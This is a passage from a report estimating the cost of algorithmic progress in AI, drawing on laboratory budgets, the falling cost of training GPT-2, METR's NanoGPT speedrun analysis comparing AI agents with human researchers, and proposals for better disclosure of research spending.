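The case also counts the whole budget as spending on software research, although part of it pays for final training runs and product work. If only half goes on software research, the costs halve. The case treats the company as the only source of its progress, although the company also uses ideas from universities and rivals. It also assumes that progress stays steady and would have been the same without larger training runs. The second assumption is doubtful if some of the measured gain came from scale.

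A laboratory also can't work out what an extra dollar would buy from the average cost in this case alone. With threefold progress, the company spends $18 billion in the first year, or about $166 million for each 1 percent gain in efficiency. If λ is 1, a further 1 percent that year would cost about the same. If λ is 0.5, it would cost twice as much, because some of the new work would duplicate what others were already doing.

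The choice of row matters most, and the evidence doesn't settle it. According to Epoch AI, the error ranges on published estimates for the first stage of training run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A tenfold gain would take 24 years at the bottom of that range and five months at the top. Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, but he points out that training would then have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs don't look that different. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a lower estimate of perhaps tenfold in total since 2018 for ordinary improvements to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself.

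A tenfold software gain and a tenfold increase in training compute should have about the same effect on capability, but laboratories have good reason to pay for both. The extra compute improves one model, while the software gain also reduces the cost of training later ones, saving $3.5 billion on a run that would otherwise cost $3.9 billion. The software gain would pay for itself after about five such runs if it costs $18 billion, or after more than twenty if it costs $82 billion.

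### The falling price of GPT-2

Small models offer more direct evidence, since anyone can train one and publish the cost. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who maintains a public program for training small language models. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 chips for a week, which would have cost about $43,000 at the rental prices of the time. In January 2026, Karpathy used his program to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. The training took three hours on eight H100 chips and cost $73.

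That is a 600-fold fall in the price of copying GPT-2, not in the price of the research behind the improvements. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimates that computing became about 11 times cheaper between 2019 and 2024, which would leave roughly a 54-fold gain from software and data. But that estimate is based on twice the 16-bit speed that Nvidia specifies for the H100. With Nvidia's figure, the gain from software and data is about 107-fold.

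Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold fall in training time, which is a different quantity again. METR (2026) traces this figure to an analysis by Parker Whitfill, who held the hardware fixed but counted methods that make the same calculations run faster. Hans Gundlach put the fall in cost at about 75-fold. Whitfill and Gundlach agree much more closely on the number of calculations needed, which fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30-fold over seven years.

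The agreement matters because software progress in AI usually means needing fewer calculations for the same result, not fewer hours. Replacing 2.5-fold yearly progress with 1.65-fold in the estimate for OpenAI lowers r from 0.8 to about 0.4. An r of 0.4 would be too low for large models if some gains grow with scale. The 1.65-fold rate also leaves out better data, which would raise it to about 2.2-fold a year according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*.

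### What people pay for 1 percent

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The contest is useful for estimating what an improvement costs because each record comes with its code and a description.

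METR (2026) estimated the cost of the human work. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and brought a combined speedup of 9.8 percent. It then had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised those estimates by 58 percent to match the interviews. The total came to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

The cost of a 1 percent improvement rose from about $200 early in the contest, when contributors mostly applied published methods, to about $2,500 after the nineteenth record. An original idea took roughly eight times as many hours per 1 percent as a borrowed one. The early figure therefore mostly reflects the cost of copying and excludes what other researchers spent on inventing the methods. In the April analysis, METR attributed a 6.7-fold speedup to imported ideas, a 3-fold speedup to adapted ideas and a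 1.6-fold speedup to ideas invented for the contest.

In the later phase, the cost of a given improvement hardly changed as training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5. If that is right, β was close to zero and the next step cost no more than the average step. This surprised METR, which doubted that it would hold over a wider range. The contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved but the remaining ideas had become harder to find, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

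The $2,500 figure is rough. The six records from the interviews took from 4 to 53 hours per 1 percent improvement. One contributor also mentioned about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year, which METR left out because it did not belong to any single record. Including it would raise the total for the whole contest by almost a third.

At a large laboratory, the same 1 percent cost about $166 million in the threefold case, roughly 66,000 times the NanoGPT price. A NanoGPT contributor can test an idea in a couple of minutes on rented chips, whereas a laboratory needs to know whether it still works in a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Some NanoGPT tricks probably won't work at that scale, though the contest also produced Muon, a training method that developers of much larger models later adopted.

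### Comparing people with AI systems

METR measured the value of AI agents against what an improvement costs when people make it. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find easy gains cheaply and then stall, so they are better value than people below the horizon and worse value above it.

METR started six AI models from the seventy-eighth record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

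The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1 percent speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human price tenfold lengthens the horizon 120-fold for one model and 59-fold for the other, and in the first row the two models rank in the opposite order. A horizon of $3,300 is therefore good evidence that agents had become useful on this task by July 2026, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much money they save.

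METR probably understated the agents' efficiency. The agents spent between 70 and 90 percent of their budget on experiments because METR gave them 32 chips to use continuously, but cheaper experiments would not have raised the final speedup much. The starting code also contained improvements found by other agents, which left fewer easy ones. METR tested agents working alone, so the results don't show what people could do with AI help. Laboratories have since released stronger models. Once an agent beats people at every budget, it has no expenditure horizon, and METR suggests measuring its cost per 1 percent improvement instead.

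### Which figures are most reliable

An error factor of 2 means that the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. The factors in this table are rough judgements based on the spread of the estimates.

| Quantity | Estimate | Error factor | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of chip density | 25% a year (continuous rate) | 1.2 | Different chip layouts |
| Cost of a training run of 10²⁵ calculations | $22 million | 2.5 | Chip prices and utilisation |
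| Research cost of doubling chip density | $60 billion | 3 | Which companies to count |
| Human cost of a 1% speedup in NanoGPT | $2,500 | 4 | Two interviews, uncounted work |
| Yearly software progress in AI | 10-fold | 5 | Undisclosed training compute |
| Cost of 15 index points from compute alone | $3.5 billion | 8 | How much capability compute buys |
| Cost of a tenfold software gain | $18 billion | 20 | Rate of software progress |
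| AI labour's share of research spending | Unknown | No useful limit | No published figures |

The errors compound from one row of the table to the next. A 5-fold uncertainty in the rate of software progress becomes a roughly 20-fold uncertainty in the price of a software gain, not counting uncertainty about how much of the budget paid for it. Most of that range lies above the $18 billion estimate, since even 50-fold yearly progress would only cut the price to $8 billion.

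### How to get better estimates

Better data on software progress would help most. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and to measure efficiency gains at several sizes of training run. These measurements need not cost much. If a run of 10²⁵ calculations costs $22 million, one of 10²³ costs about $220,000. At that rate, a laboratory could train models with its methods from each of the past six years, at four sizes from 10²⁰ to 10²³ calculations, for about $1.5 million. The results would show how fast its software had improved and whether the gains grew with scale, but not what happens in the largest runs.

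Separating the contributions of people and computing requires an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. How precisely the experiment measured their effects would depend on the number of teams. Suppose 10 of 20 teams receive four times as much computing as the others, and luck typically makes a team's progress differ from the average by a factor of two. The estimated elasticity of progress with respect to computing would have a standard error of about 0.22, which is too large to distinguish 0.2 from 0.6 reliably. With 80 teams, half of them receiving the extra computing, the standard error would be about 0.11.

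Eighty human teams would be very expensive, but 80 runs like METR's would cost at most $800,000. Those runs would measure the value of computing to AI researchers on one small task, which may differ from its value to people working on large models. Laboratories could measure its value to their own staff by partly randomizing how they ration chips. The American supercomputer network's formula had a comparable effect, giving similar projects different amounts of computing.

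Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying research managers, which would be cheaper still. But managers would have to guess how much extra staff or computing would help, and people have overestimated the effect of AI on their own work. Laboratories could check the guesses against what happened when a team received more chips.

Estimates of research effort would improve if companies disclosed how much they spend on researchers, data, experiments, final training runs and AI labour, along with the price of a chip-hour. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to build their own price index, since outsiders can't. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) judge that companies could fairly easily report how many researchers they have, how they use their computing power and what share of their research spending goes to computing.

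No single figure would be enough. For example, headcount might fall because AI had replaced researchers or because money had run short, and it could rise during automation if the remaining human work became more valuable.

Companies have reason to keep such figures secret, because they reveal strategy. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. These totals would be enough to estimate r for the field.

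Mandatory reporting has already improved the evidence. Stock-market rules led MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic to publish figures that outsiders previously had to estimate, but those rules exist to inform investors and don't require a separate figure for AI labour. Anthropic has also begun to report on the resources its automated research uses, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). A reporting rule would be most useful if it required every leading laboratory to use the same categories each year, because estimating r requires growth rates, which can't be calculated from a single year's accounts.
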